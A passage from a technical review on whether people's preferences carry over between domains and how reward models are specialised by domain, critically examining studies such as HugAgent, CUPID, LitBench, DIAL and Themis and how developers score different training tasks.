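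Daily routine is different, because removing the records of when people slept and woke had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues explain that other events already contain this information. For example, a dinner logged at midnight shows roughly when someone goes to bed. Inferring bedtime this way relies on evidence of the same habit, so it doesn't require any taste to carry over between domains.

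A more serious problem is that a language model invented about half of the events, because the participants' own entries were sparse. It used a summary of each person's survey answers and planted clues to some of those answers in the events. One type of clue was deliberately cross-domain. A model being tested might therefore infer someone's taste in films from a shopping trip because the first model put the clue there.

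A check by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the synthetic events supply most of the signal, although the researchers argue that these events strengthen a signal that was already present. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.7% without a log, 38.1% with the real events and 49.1% with the synthetic ones added, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the synthetic events. Qwen3.6-27B scored 36.0%, 38.6% and 49.1% in the same conditions. The survey answers come from real people, but the results of the drop-one and keep-only tests depend heavily on the events the language model wrote.

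Lifestyle preferences also differ from what a reward model scores. Knowing that someone likes quiet evenings helps in choosing which restaurant to suggest, but it is less clear that it would help predict whether they want the suggestions in a table, or one suggestion instead of ten. Annotators often disagree about such choices. The survey's questions also differ between areas, so researchers cannot use them to compare the weight of a single feature across areas, as they could with response length in code and advice.

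### Opinions on three policies

The main results in *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) come only from real people. A chatbot interviewed 54 participants about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing density, and asked follow-up questions about their reasons. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their views and how new facts would change those views.

Language models then had two tasks. One was to infer a person's current view, for example whether more reliable technology would make that person more or less favourable to cameras. The other was to predict the person's ratings after a change in the facts, such as a rule that deletes footage after two days. Li and colleagues varied which interview the model could read. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, counting a predicted rating as correct if it was close to the real one.

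| What the model could read | GPT-4o, current view | GPT-4o, changed view | Qwen2.5-32B, current view | Qwen2.5-32B, changed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 | 77.2 | 59.0 |
| The person's interview on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 | 55.8 | 33.1 |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5 | 39.3 | 60.4 | 38.2 |
| Only demographic facts about the person | 58.5 | 39.8 | 50.9 | 32.1 |

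When GPT-4o inferred a person's current views, an interview with that person on another topic helped no more than a few demographic facts. Such an interview added about five points when Qwen inferred current views. On the other task, it added about five points for GPT-4o and one for Qwen. Qwen did better with a stranger's interview on the topic being tested than with the person's own interview on a different topic.

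Always giving the most common answer is right for 65.8% of the current views and 58.2% of the changed ones. This beats every condition in the table except the person's own interview on the same topic, so a model with an interview on the wrong topic would have done better to ignore it and give the most common answer.

Inconsistent labels, discussed in the previous section, can't explain the drop. Thirteen participants answered the questions again two weeks later and gave the same answers about current views 84.8% of the time, so the labels were consistent enough to allow a score well above 58.6%.

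This suggests that ρ is close to zero for policy opinions, but a model's accuracy depends on its skill as well as on how consistent people are. Someone may show distrust of government in all three interviews, and GPT-4o may fail to make the connection. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the models, which they think match words within a topic instead of reasoning about the person. One could measure people's consistency without a language model by checking whether participants who gave similar answers on healthcare also gave similar answers on zoning.

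Transfer is also hard because the questions are narrow. For example, a conversation about health insurance contains no direct evidence of whether better technology would change someone's mind about cameras. A taste for short answers could carry over more easily, since length means much the same thing in every domain.

### One person's history, another person's choices

The next test used choices between texts, which are closer to preference pairs. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model called AlignXplore+ to read a user's past choices and summarise their preferences in plain English. A second language model reads the summary and predicts which of two items the user will choose. A written summary can go into any model's prompt, unlike a list of numbers fitted to one system, so a dialogue system could in theory share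 it with a news site.

To test this, Liu and colleagues combined AlignX, a dataset of choices between conversational replies, with MIND, a dataset of clicks on news articles. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| System | Dialogue history, news choices | News history, dialogue choices |
|---|---|---|
| AlignXplore+ | 74.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, writing its own summaries | 57.9% | 50.4% |
| TALLRec, which uses the raw history | 49.9% | 49.8% |

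The 74.9% is less impressive because each test "user" combines one person's history with another person's choices. Nobody appears in both datasets. Liu and colleagues turned each user's history into an embedding, found the 1,000 pairs of users with the most similar histories across the two datasets, and swapped their choices.

If a man who chats about football is matched with a woman who reads about football, a summary of his chats will help predict her next click. This shows that the summary preserves his interests in a form another system can use. But the test has no data on the same person in both domains, so it can't show that either person's taste carries over. The matching also selected pairs with similar interests, while a real user's interests may differ between the two domains.

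The reverse direction is closer to what a reward model does, because it involves choosing between replies. The result was 51.1%, which is indistinguishable from guessing over 1,000 choices. Liu and colleagues attribute this to news clicks containing less information than conversations. Another possible reason is that two replies to the same post are usually about the same subject, so knowing that somebody follows football doesn't help predict a choice that depends on something else, such as tone or level of detail.

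### Users built to be consistent

If tastes do carry over, personality is an obvious possible cause. Psychologists often describe it by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Introversion, for example, might lead someone to prefer a quiet holiday, a film at home and an online course.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, tested whether language models can use such patterns. They started from PrefEval, an existing set of synthetic preferences and multiple-choice questions, and scored every preference and answer option on the five traits. A model then had to choose the option that suited a user, without seeing that user's relevant preference. It was given either no information about the user or several of the user's preferences on other subjects. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 1,200 synthetic examples of their own, which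 cover the high and low ends of each trait equally.

| Preferences the model saw | PrefEval | New examples (Gemma 3 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 25.75% |
| Five, reflecting a mixture of traits | 67.5% | 29.25% |
| Five, all matching the trait behind the question | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| Five matching and two that don't match | 72.92% | 61.75% |

The rise from 46.25% to 82.5% shows that a language model can use a consistent personality when there is one. It is not strong evidence that people have a single profile, because no person holds these preferences. Zhao and colleagues grouped five preferences because they shared a trait label, then asked a question whose right answer also fitted that label. In effect, they invented a user with no γ, so the experiment doesn't measure how consistent people are.

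Trait matching also accounts for only 15 of the 36 points of accuracy gained on PrefEval, since preferences with mixed traits raised accuracy by the other 21. Perhaps any list of preferences leads a model to favour an option that suits a particular person over the generally sensible one. On the new examples, mixed preferences hardly helped, so matching accounted for nearly all of the gain.

In practice, nobody labels a user's history by trait, so a system has to find the relevant preferences itself. When a standard search tool selected them by similarity of meaning, accuracy on the new examples was 30.25%. Training the tool to select preferences with the same underlying trait raised accuracy to 43%, still well below the 63% reached with the correct labels.

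Zhao and colleagues had fifteen human annotators take a Big Five test and then judge questions written for their own strongest trait. The annotators preferred the intended option to the other three 91% of the time. This is not good evidence that traits predict tastes, because the study didn't test whether people with the opposite trait would reject the same options. Some of the options may have appealed to everyone.

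### Users built to change their minds

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, assumed the opposite, that what a person wants depends on the situation. One of their simulated users is a researcher who writes papers with two colleagues. In papers with Dr. Chen, the researcher wants the text to concentrate on classical methods, because they have argued about this before. In papers with Dr. Park, who favours computational methods, the researcher wants the text to concentrate on those instead.

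A language model generated 252 such characters. Each has eight people, places, tools or activities in their life, with a preference tied to each one, and at least two of those preferences conflict. Other models acted out conversations in which the character asks for help, mentions the relevant person or thing, and complains about the answers until one satisfies the preference. The complaints only hint at what the character wants. Each test consists of eight of these conversations and a new request.

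The 756 tests are divided equally into three kinds. In the consistent kind, at least one earlier conversation has the same context and preference as the new request. The contrastive kind adds a conversation in which a different context comes with the opposite preference. In the changing kind, the character used to want the opposite in the same context, so a model has to identify which conversation is more recent.

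The model being tested must state the preference that applies to the new request, and separately write an answer that satisfies it. GPT-4o scores the stated preference by splitting it and the true preference into short checklists and comparing them. Precision is the share of the model's list that belongs to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference that the model found. None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The models often failed to recognise which conversations were relevant. Those that inferred preferences better also tended to write better answers, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores.

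The ten models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before, so current models may well do better. The scores don't measure how often real people's preferences conflict, because Kim and colleagues wrote the conflicts into the characters. Human annotators rated the requests 4.08 out of 5 for realism, but a request can be realistic even if few people have such sharply opposed preferences.

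In the example of the two colleagues, both requests are about academic writing, so a profile for that domain would average two opposite wishes. If real preferences are often like this, splitting a user's profile by domain will not be enough, and a system would also have to record the circumstances in which the user expressed each preference.

### Measuring it for AI answers

None of these five studies can be used to estimate ρ for a reward model, because that requires the same real people to choose between AI answers in several domains. HugAgent follows real people across domains but records their opinions on policy. JARVIS-Bench also follows real people across domains, but it records lifestyle preferences, and its logs are half synthetic. The other three studies don't follow any real person across domains.

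The study proposed earlier for comparing disagreement between domains would also collect the choices needed to answer this question. Researchers would only have to correlate the weight each person gives to length in code with the weight they give to it in advice.

This correlation would be too low, because a few dozen votes give only a noisy estimate of anyone's weight. Splitting each person's votes in a domain into two halves shows how noisy. If r(code, advice) is the correlation between weights from half of the code votes and half of the advice votes, and r(code, code) is the correlation between the two halves of the code votes, then

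ρ = r(code, advice) / √(r(code, code) × r(advice, advice))

Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between two domains and 0.4 between two halves of each domain. Then ρ is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the raw correlation of 0.2 understates how much taste carries over.

If length preferences vary as much as Fradkin and colleagues found, 50 votes from each of 200 people in each of two domains would give an estimate of ρ with a standard error of about 0.14. That is precise enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.8. The total would be 20,000 votes, roughly half the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

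Some preferences may also carry over more than others. Someone who likes brief answers because they read on a phone may want them in every domain, while someone who likes jokes may not want them in medical advice. A developer could then apply what it learns about a user's preferred length to all their requests, but learn their taste in humour separately for each domain.

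## How are reward models specialised by domain, and what does it gain?

Researchers have also tested whether domains need separate reward models by training one for a single domain, such as creative writing or code, and measuring how well it predicts the preferred answers there. These specialised models usually predict better than general ones. It is less clear whether they do so because people want something different in those domains or because the models have seen more relevant examples of what people want everywhere.

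### Four personas and three training stages

In an early attempt to specialise reward models by domain, Cheng, Xie and colleagues at Tencent (2023) built the Domain-Specific Preference (DSP) dataset, described in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. It has four domains: academy, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They took 13,000 instructions from an existing dataset and had ChatGPT answer each one four times, as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk show host and a poet. They kept the original answer as a fifth, "normal" one. In each domain, the matching persona's answer counts as better than the other four.

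No person chose between these answers, so DSP contains no evidence about human taste. Its four domains are more like audiences than kinds of task, because every instruction has a preferred answer in each domain. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone who asks about the most valuable films may want an analysis of the acting and camerawork if they are at a film seminar, but commercial facts if they are at a business event.

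Specialisation was therefore bound to help. For the same prompt, the researcher's answer beats the poet's in the academy pairs and loses to it in the literature pairs, so a single model given only the prompt and the answer must get one of these wrong. It can rank every pair that contains the normal answer correctly, which is a quarter of all pairs, but only about half of the rest, so its accuracy over the four domains can't exceed 62.5%. Separate models averaged 83.1%. They could do this by recognising each persona's style, since the talk show host's answers are the easiest to read and the researcher's the hardest.

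The training method is of more lasting interest. It has three stages:

1. Start from a pretrained language model (LLaMA-7B worked better than a version already tuned to follow instructions).
2. Train it as a reward model on general preferences, such as Anthropic's 91,000 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. Continue training on the pairs from one domain.

Without the second stage, average accuracy on DSP fell from 83.1% to 77.9%. Training on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness helped the model learn to prefer a poet's answer, presumably because it taught the model how to compare answers. Adding two other general datasets to that stage gave an average of 82.2%, so the extra general data didn't improve accuracy in the domain.

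The third stage had a cost, because accuracy on the general preferences fell as the model learned its domain. Cheng and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. One was to use the larger mix of general data in the second stage. The other was to add an imitation term in the third:

loss = ranking loss + μ · imitation loss

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the imitation loss also trains the network to predict the preferred answer word by word. With μ at 0.1, the model kept much more of its general accuracy, and its average on DSP fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%. Raising μ to 1 clearly reduced accuracy in the domain.

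### Creative writing without obvious errors

Creative writing is a better test, because people supplied the labels and probably judge writing by a different standard. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models on pairs of texts with no objective mistakes in either text. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

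Twenty language models wrote texts for requests in 51 categories, from cover letters to fan fiction. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too different.

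Four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ying and colleagues also tested three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging. These averaged about 65% over both languages. The best one scored 81.8% in English, which the abstract gives as the accuracy of such models generally. The table shows the English results for two models of each type.

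| Genre | Skywork-Llama-8B (standard) | RM-Mistral-7B (standard) | RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B (generative) | RM-R1-Qwen-7B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 53.6 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Promotional writing | 56.3 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| Non-fiction | 60.6 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 91.4 |
| Fiction | 49.0 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| Humour | 52.2 | 64.9 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| Poetry | 56.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
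| Scripts | 65.2 | 78.3 | 52.2 | 85.9 |
| Role-play | 41.4 | 44.8 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| All | 53.1 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 81.8 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has to reason explicitly to judge subjective quality. The table only weakly supports this, since RM-Mistral, which does no reasoning, does as well in English as the larger generative model. A single model accounts for most of the difference between the two types, and its success may be due to its training data.

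The 52.7% is also less reliable than it looks. One of the four standard models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. Its English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-27B in seven of the eight genres and overall, which is almost certainly a copying error. RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, nearly nine standard errors above chance, so not all standard models perform at chance level.

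Some models' accuracy swings widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. Ying and colleagues take such swings as a sign that the models have memorised brittle rules for each genre. But these two scores equal 2 out of 11 and 9 out of 11, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs. A model guessing at random on 11 pairs would get either 2 or fewer right or 9 or more right about one time in fifteen. English poetry, scripts and role-play seem to have between 23 and 29 pairs each. In the five larger English genres, Skywork-Llama's accuracy ranges only from 49% to 61%.

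The texts aren't closely matched in length either. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer (962 and 792). The annotators were also trained for eight hours on a scale that puts originality above competence. They had standards for each genre, but used the same scale for short stories and meeting minutes, even though many readers would be happy with competent, predictable minutes. Some of the models' choices that were counted as errors may therefore be wrong only by this scale.

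Even with perfect data, the benchmark could show only that existing models judge writing poorly. Finding out whether specialisation helps requires training a model on preferences about writing.

### Training on stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its preference data from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote on each other's work. It pairs stories and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 from 2023 onwards.

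Upvotes are a crude label, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and their upvote counts had to differ by at least 25%. The story with more upvotes also had to be the later one, so that it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

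| Model | Agreement with Reddit's votes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained judge | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained judge | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained judge | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained judge | 73% |
| Best generative model trained to give reasons, then choose | 72% |
| Llama-8B, trained as a standard reward model | 78% |

"Untrained" here means not trained on the story pairs. Comparing the two Llama models suggests that specialisation gained 20 percentage points. But the untrained Llama was a chatbot acting as a judge, so some of that gain may come from learning to compare texts at all, which a general reward model has also learned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, came within five points of the specialist without training on the story pairs. It dates from early 2025, and current models may now match the specialist.

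Reasoning made the trained models worse, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues found. The models had learned to reason from explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote, so they may also have picked up GPT-4.1's ideas about fiction.

Filtering to reduce flaws in the labels mattered more than adding data from the right domain. Fein and colleagues trained small models on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, and on 1.03 million pairs, twenty times as many as in the filtered set, with the timing rule but without balancing for length. Their accuracy levelled off at 65% and 70%, below that of a model trained on the filtered set, and the second model strongly preferred longer stories. The comparison somewhat favours the filtered set because the test pairs went through the same filters.

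### What the story model learned

It is unclear whether the model learned what people want from fiction or what Reddit's users vote for. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist, wordplay or a surprising joke, while losers felt dry or confusing. This may reflect the taste of fiction readers, but Movva and colleagues found that jokes also win votes in Reddit threads unrelated to fiction.

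In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote dozens of stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. A different group of judges, 46 paid workers in the United States and Britain, then compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model had rated best 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance.

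This is far below 78%, even though the pairs were those the reward model scored furthest apart. But the 78% is agreement with the combined votes of many readers, whereas the 57% is agreement with one reader at a time, and individual readers often disagree. In the study of story pairs described earlier, two students preferred the same story only 52% of the time. We would expect this if readers split about 60 to 40 on a typical pair, and then even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match only 60% of individual choices. If the paid workers were as divided as the students, the story model was already close to the best that any single score could do for everyone.

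These results don't show whether the specialised model did better because people judge fiction differently or because its training data was more relevant. Testing this would require a pooled model of the same size that had also trained on the story pairs. If the pooled model also reached 78%, fiction would need its own training data but not a separate reward model.

### Where LLM judges and people differ

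If a general LLM judge matched people in some domains but not others, developers would know where they most need human labels. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for systematic differences on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. Their model is

judge's score = s · people's score + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

where each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and s allows for the judge using a different scale. If g is zero for a feature, the judge values it exactly as much as people do. A negative g means that people value it more.

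All six judges put significantly less weight than people did on length and creativity, and significantly more on bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini to divide the requests into technical and non-technical. After they corrected for testing many features at once, the only significant differences were on non-technical requests. The researchers suggest that judges and people differ mainly on subjective content, but warn that dividing the data left fewer votes in each group.

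The estimates for GPT-4.1 show why the warning matters.

| Feature | All requests | Non-technical | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| Creativity | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The differences are about the same size for technical requests as for others. The technical differences are less certain, probably because there were fewer technical requests, so they miss the threshold. The result therefore gives no good reason to trust a general judge more on code than on poems. People seemed to value coherence more than GPT-4.1 did on technical requests (−0.55) but hardly more on others (−0.03). With dozens of features and several judges, a few differences like this would appear by chance.

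### Making the reward model ignore the domain

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, take the opposite approach to specialisation. Their method, DIAL, is meant to transfer what a reward model learns from a source domain with plenty of labels to a target domain with none. They assume that people's preferences are much the same in both domains.

DIAL adds two small networks to a language model. One is an ordinary reward head, trained on the source labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other is a critic, which gives every text a number and is trained to make the average for source texts as different as possible from the average for target texts. A penalty stops these numbers from changing too steeply between similar texts, so the largest difference the critic can achieve approximates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to move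 one set of points onto the other. The language model is trained to shrink this distance while keeping the source loss low. If this works, good Korean answers end up near good English ones in its internal representation, and the reward head can score both.

Wu and Choudhury justify the two losses with a bound:

error in target ≤ error in source + K · W / 2

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to another. The first loss reduces the error in the source domain and the second reduces W. But the proof measures the source and target errors against the same true reward, which amounts to assuming that the domain shift α is zero. If people want short code and long advice, a network that treats the two as indistinguishable will apply the wrong length preference to the target domain, however small W becomes.

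They tried four kinds of transfer with a small model, Gemma-2B. The last row gives rank correlation with human scores, and the others give accuracy.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean text → noisy internet text | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 labelled examples → the full dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
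| Short fragments of arguments → whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the first three rows, people want the same thing in the source and the target. The Korean pairs are translations of Reddit answers with their original labels, so a legal answer labelled as better in English is also labelled as better in Korean. DIAL did well in these rows, and across languages it matched a model trained on labels from the target. The task itself changes only for essays, since judging a whole essay involves structure that a fragment doesn't have. On essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that adds an imitation term did slightly better (0.562 against 0.556).

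Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network can align two domains incorrectly. In their example, the task is to pick the odd one out, which is a vegetable among fruits in the source domain and a fruit among vegetables in the target. The network may match the wrong groups and learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which works only in the source. The same could happen with any preference that reverses between domains, and without target labels the developer would have no warning.

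### What transfers when nobody adapts the model

Karouzos and colleagues, whose volunteers compared answers about engineering and cooking, mainly studied how a language model that learns preferences in one domain performs in another. They tested three changes of domain: from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing those about violence. GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's summaries and answers were better than ones written by people. In the refusal test, an automatic filter flagged unsafe replies.

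They report that helpfulness in answering questions transfers almost completely, safety partly and summarising poorly. They base this on the gap between a model's results in the source domain and the target domain, which can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Reddit summaries with DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news, a gap of 32 percentage points. But before any training it won 45.0% on Reddit and 16.0% on news, so the gap was already 29 points. Training raised its win rate by 45 points in the source domain and 42 in the target, so most of the improvement transferred.

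GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, won 58.8% on news, hardly more than DPO, and did much worse than DPO on Reddit posts. The weaker Reddit result is why its gap was only 3.8 points, so the small gap doesn't show that GRPO is much more robust.

On cooking questions, the gap was small partly because there was little to transfer. Training on engineering answers left Llama's win rate unchanged at about 61%. The score fell to 57.6% under a different judge, which was instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the trained model wrote mainly about smoke, burning fat and the risk of fire. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the original judge was insensitive to this kind of mismatch.

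Training Llama to imitate good answers about cybercrime barely improved the safety of its replies to either cybercrime or violent requests. When training did improve safety on cybercrime, the improvement could carry over to violent requests. OLMo-3-7B, trained with KTO, which uses separate good and bad examples, gave safe replies to 74.5% of the cybercrime prompts and 76.5% of the violent ones.

### More relevant data, with the same preference

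Another experiment by Karouzos and colleagues bears on why specialisation works. A larger language model, the teacher, wrote new outputs for both the source and target domains, and the researchers labelled the teacher's text as better than the original in every pair. The rule for what counts as better was therefore the same in both domains. The table shows how often Llama's news summaries won after DPO on each kind of data.

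| Training pairs | Win rate on news |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts, human preferences | 58.1% |
| Reddit posts, teacher preferred | 62.9% |
| News articles, teacher preferred | 78.5% |

Using the teacher's text instead of human preferences added about 5 points, and moving the same rule from Reddit to news added almost 16. A model can therefore gain a lot from training in its own domain even when the preference is the same everywhere, so a gain like the one in LitBench is weak evidence that people's preferences are different for fiction. The experiment also suggests that specialisation may not need much data, because most methods did about as well with a tenth of the teacher's data.

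However, training on the teacher's data made the summaries less varied. A measure of how much a model's summaries of the same text differ in meaning fell from 0.24 with DPO on human preferences to less than 0.1 with the teacher's data. About 10% of the summaries followed a stock pattern that opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those written by people. The teacher's own rate was 10.5%, so the loss of variety seems to come from copying the teacher, not from specialising in news.

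### Code, divided by criterion

Developers can often run code to see whether it works, so they have less need for a reward model to judge correctness. But tests don't show whether code is readable, and many programs can't run on their own. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models to judge code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

Most of the non-functional labels come from GitHub. When a programmer changes a file to fix a security hole and the project accepts the change, the new version counts as preferred to the old one on security. Several language models checked that each change had a single purpose. The training set has more than 350,000 pairs, and the benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages. The table gives accuracy on each criterion, in per cent.

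| Model | Trained for | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | general use | 87 | 65 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| CodeScaler-8B | code | 87 | 61 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | code | 74 | 58 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| AceMath-72B | maths | 85 | 62 | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| Themis-8B | code, on five criteria | 92 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 93 |

Specialising in code did not help by itself. CodeScaler is no better than a general model of the same size, and AceCodeRM is worse despite being four times as large. Paul and colleagues point out that earlier work on code rewards has concentrated on whether programs run correctly, so these models' training data probably included little about the other criteria. AceMath's training similarly carried over to judging whether an algorithm is correct but not to judging whether code is readable. Training on pairs that show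 the quality being judged helped Themis. Themis also had an advantage on this test because many of the test pairs came from GitHub through the same process as its training pairs, although from different projects and later dates.

Paul and colleagues also found that specialising by criterion within code made reward models worse. Each model trained on a single criterion, such as security, judged that criterion less well than the model trained on all five. The models improved when they were first trained on more than 110,000 mostly general preference pairs. General preferences had also helped in Cheng and colleagues' work.

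The combined model still scores higher when the instruction names the criterion that applies. Most of its training pairs came with an instruction naming one criterion. Themis-8B averaged 89.8% with such an instruction at test time and 88.2% with one that listed all five criteria. A version trained without any instructions averaged 87.9%, and the general Skywork model, also built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 80.0%. Relevant training data therefore added roughly eight points, and naming the criterion added roughly two more.

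### What specialisation costs

The most obvious cost is that each model has less data. The Arena figures used earlier give a sense of when this matters. Estimating one person-independent weight from n votes gives an error variance of about 4.2/n. A model that ignores the domain makes a squared error of α(d)² no matter how many votes it has. A separate estimate for the domain is therefore better only if

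n > 4.2 / α(d)²

Fradkin and colleagues found that the preference for length shifts by about 0.27 for each standard deviation along one of their prompt scales. Estimating a shift of that size would break even at 58 votes, compared with 420 for a shift of 0.1. But a developer rarely knows which feature has shifted. If only one of 32 features has shifted, by 0.27, and the developer re-estimates all 32, every estimate becomes noisier and the break-even point rises to about 1,800 votes. A neural network has far more than 32 things to learn, although starting from a general reward model reduces the number of labels it needs.

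Fiction and code are unusual in having free labels, which come from Reddit and GitHub. Contract drafting, for example, has no public forum where thousands of people vote on clauses.

Separate models also make the borders between domains matter more, because a small change in a request could send it to a model with different standards. If each genre in Ying and colleagues' scheme had its own reward model, the promotional writing model would score product reviews, but the non-fiction model would score film reviews. The scheme also classes argumentative essays as functional documents, like CVs, and lists role-playing both as its own genre and as a category within humour.

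Reward models trained separately for each domain would not score answers on the same scale. Bradley–Terry training produces larger gaps between answers' scores when the labels are more consistent. If annotators are more consistent about code than about essays, the code model will produce larger gaps, and a language model trained with both reward models will change more in response to the code rewards than to the essay rewards, even if people care equally about code and essays.

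Many requests also belong to more than one domain. One of the benchmark's prompts asks for a backpack marketing email that includes an immersive story about using the product and a call to action. A fiction model may reward the story and an advertising model may reward the call to action, but neither has learned how much of the email the story should take up. A developer could combine their scores, but would need preference pairs from mixed requests like this one to know how to weight them.

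## How do AI developers divide rewards by task in practice?

Companies that train large language models score a model's answers differently depending on the task. A program tests its code, a second language model checks its maths answers, and a third judges its advice. The companies' technical reports suggest they do this mainly because they can check whether code is correct but not whether advice is, rather than because people's preferences differ between domains. Most of these companies release their models' weights, so their reports may not reflect practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

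### Four kinds of score

The scoring method that needs the least compute is an automatic check, such as running a program on test cases. When a correct answer can take many forms, as in physics, developers have a language model compare the response with a known answer. Neither method depends on anyone's preferences. For requests without a single correct answer, developers use a reward model or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria that a language model applies. A rubric can cover a whole task, such as writing research reports, or just one prompt.

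The table shows the kind of score each task gets in four reports: NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

| Report | Automatic check | Model that checks the answer | Learned reward model | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | code, charts, video | maths, science | chat | chat |
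| *DeepSeek-V4* | tasks that are easy to verify | no details | replaced by the model's own judging | tasks that are hard to verify |
| *GLM-5* | some of maths, science, code and tool use | the rest of those four | writing, role-play, translation, question answering | no details |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | code, logic, following instructions | maths, science, search | other open-ended requests | research reports |

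In all four, the developers use learned preferences or written criteria for what they can't easily verify. DeepSeek explicitly divides tasks by how easily they can be verified. It has also stopped training a separate reward model that outputs only a score. Instead, the language model being trained judges answers to hard-to-verify tasks itself, using rubrics, and training improves both its judging and its answers. Moonshot AI used a similar method in *Kimi K2* (2025). Because DeepSeek's method needs only a few human annotations, the standard depends more on whoever wrote the rubrics and on the model's existing tendencies than on a large pool of annotators.

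### A coding problem and a difficult flatmate

Suppose NVIDIA's training data contains a problem from a programming contest and a request for advice on asking a flatmate to move out. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 responses to each. Every prompt belongs to a labelled training environment, and the label determines how NVIDIA scores the responses.

For the contest problem, a program compiles each solution and runs it on the problem's tests. A solution that earns full credit gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. GRPO, the training algorithm that most of these developers use, then compares the attempts with one another. In its standard form, it computes

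push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

with the average and standard deviation taken over attempts at the same prompt. If four of the 16 solutions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing solution therefore gets a push of +1.73, which makes similar solutions more likely, and each failing one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

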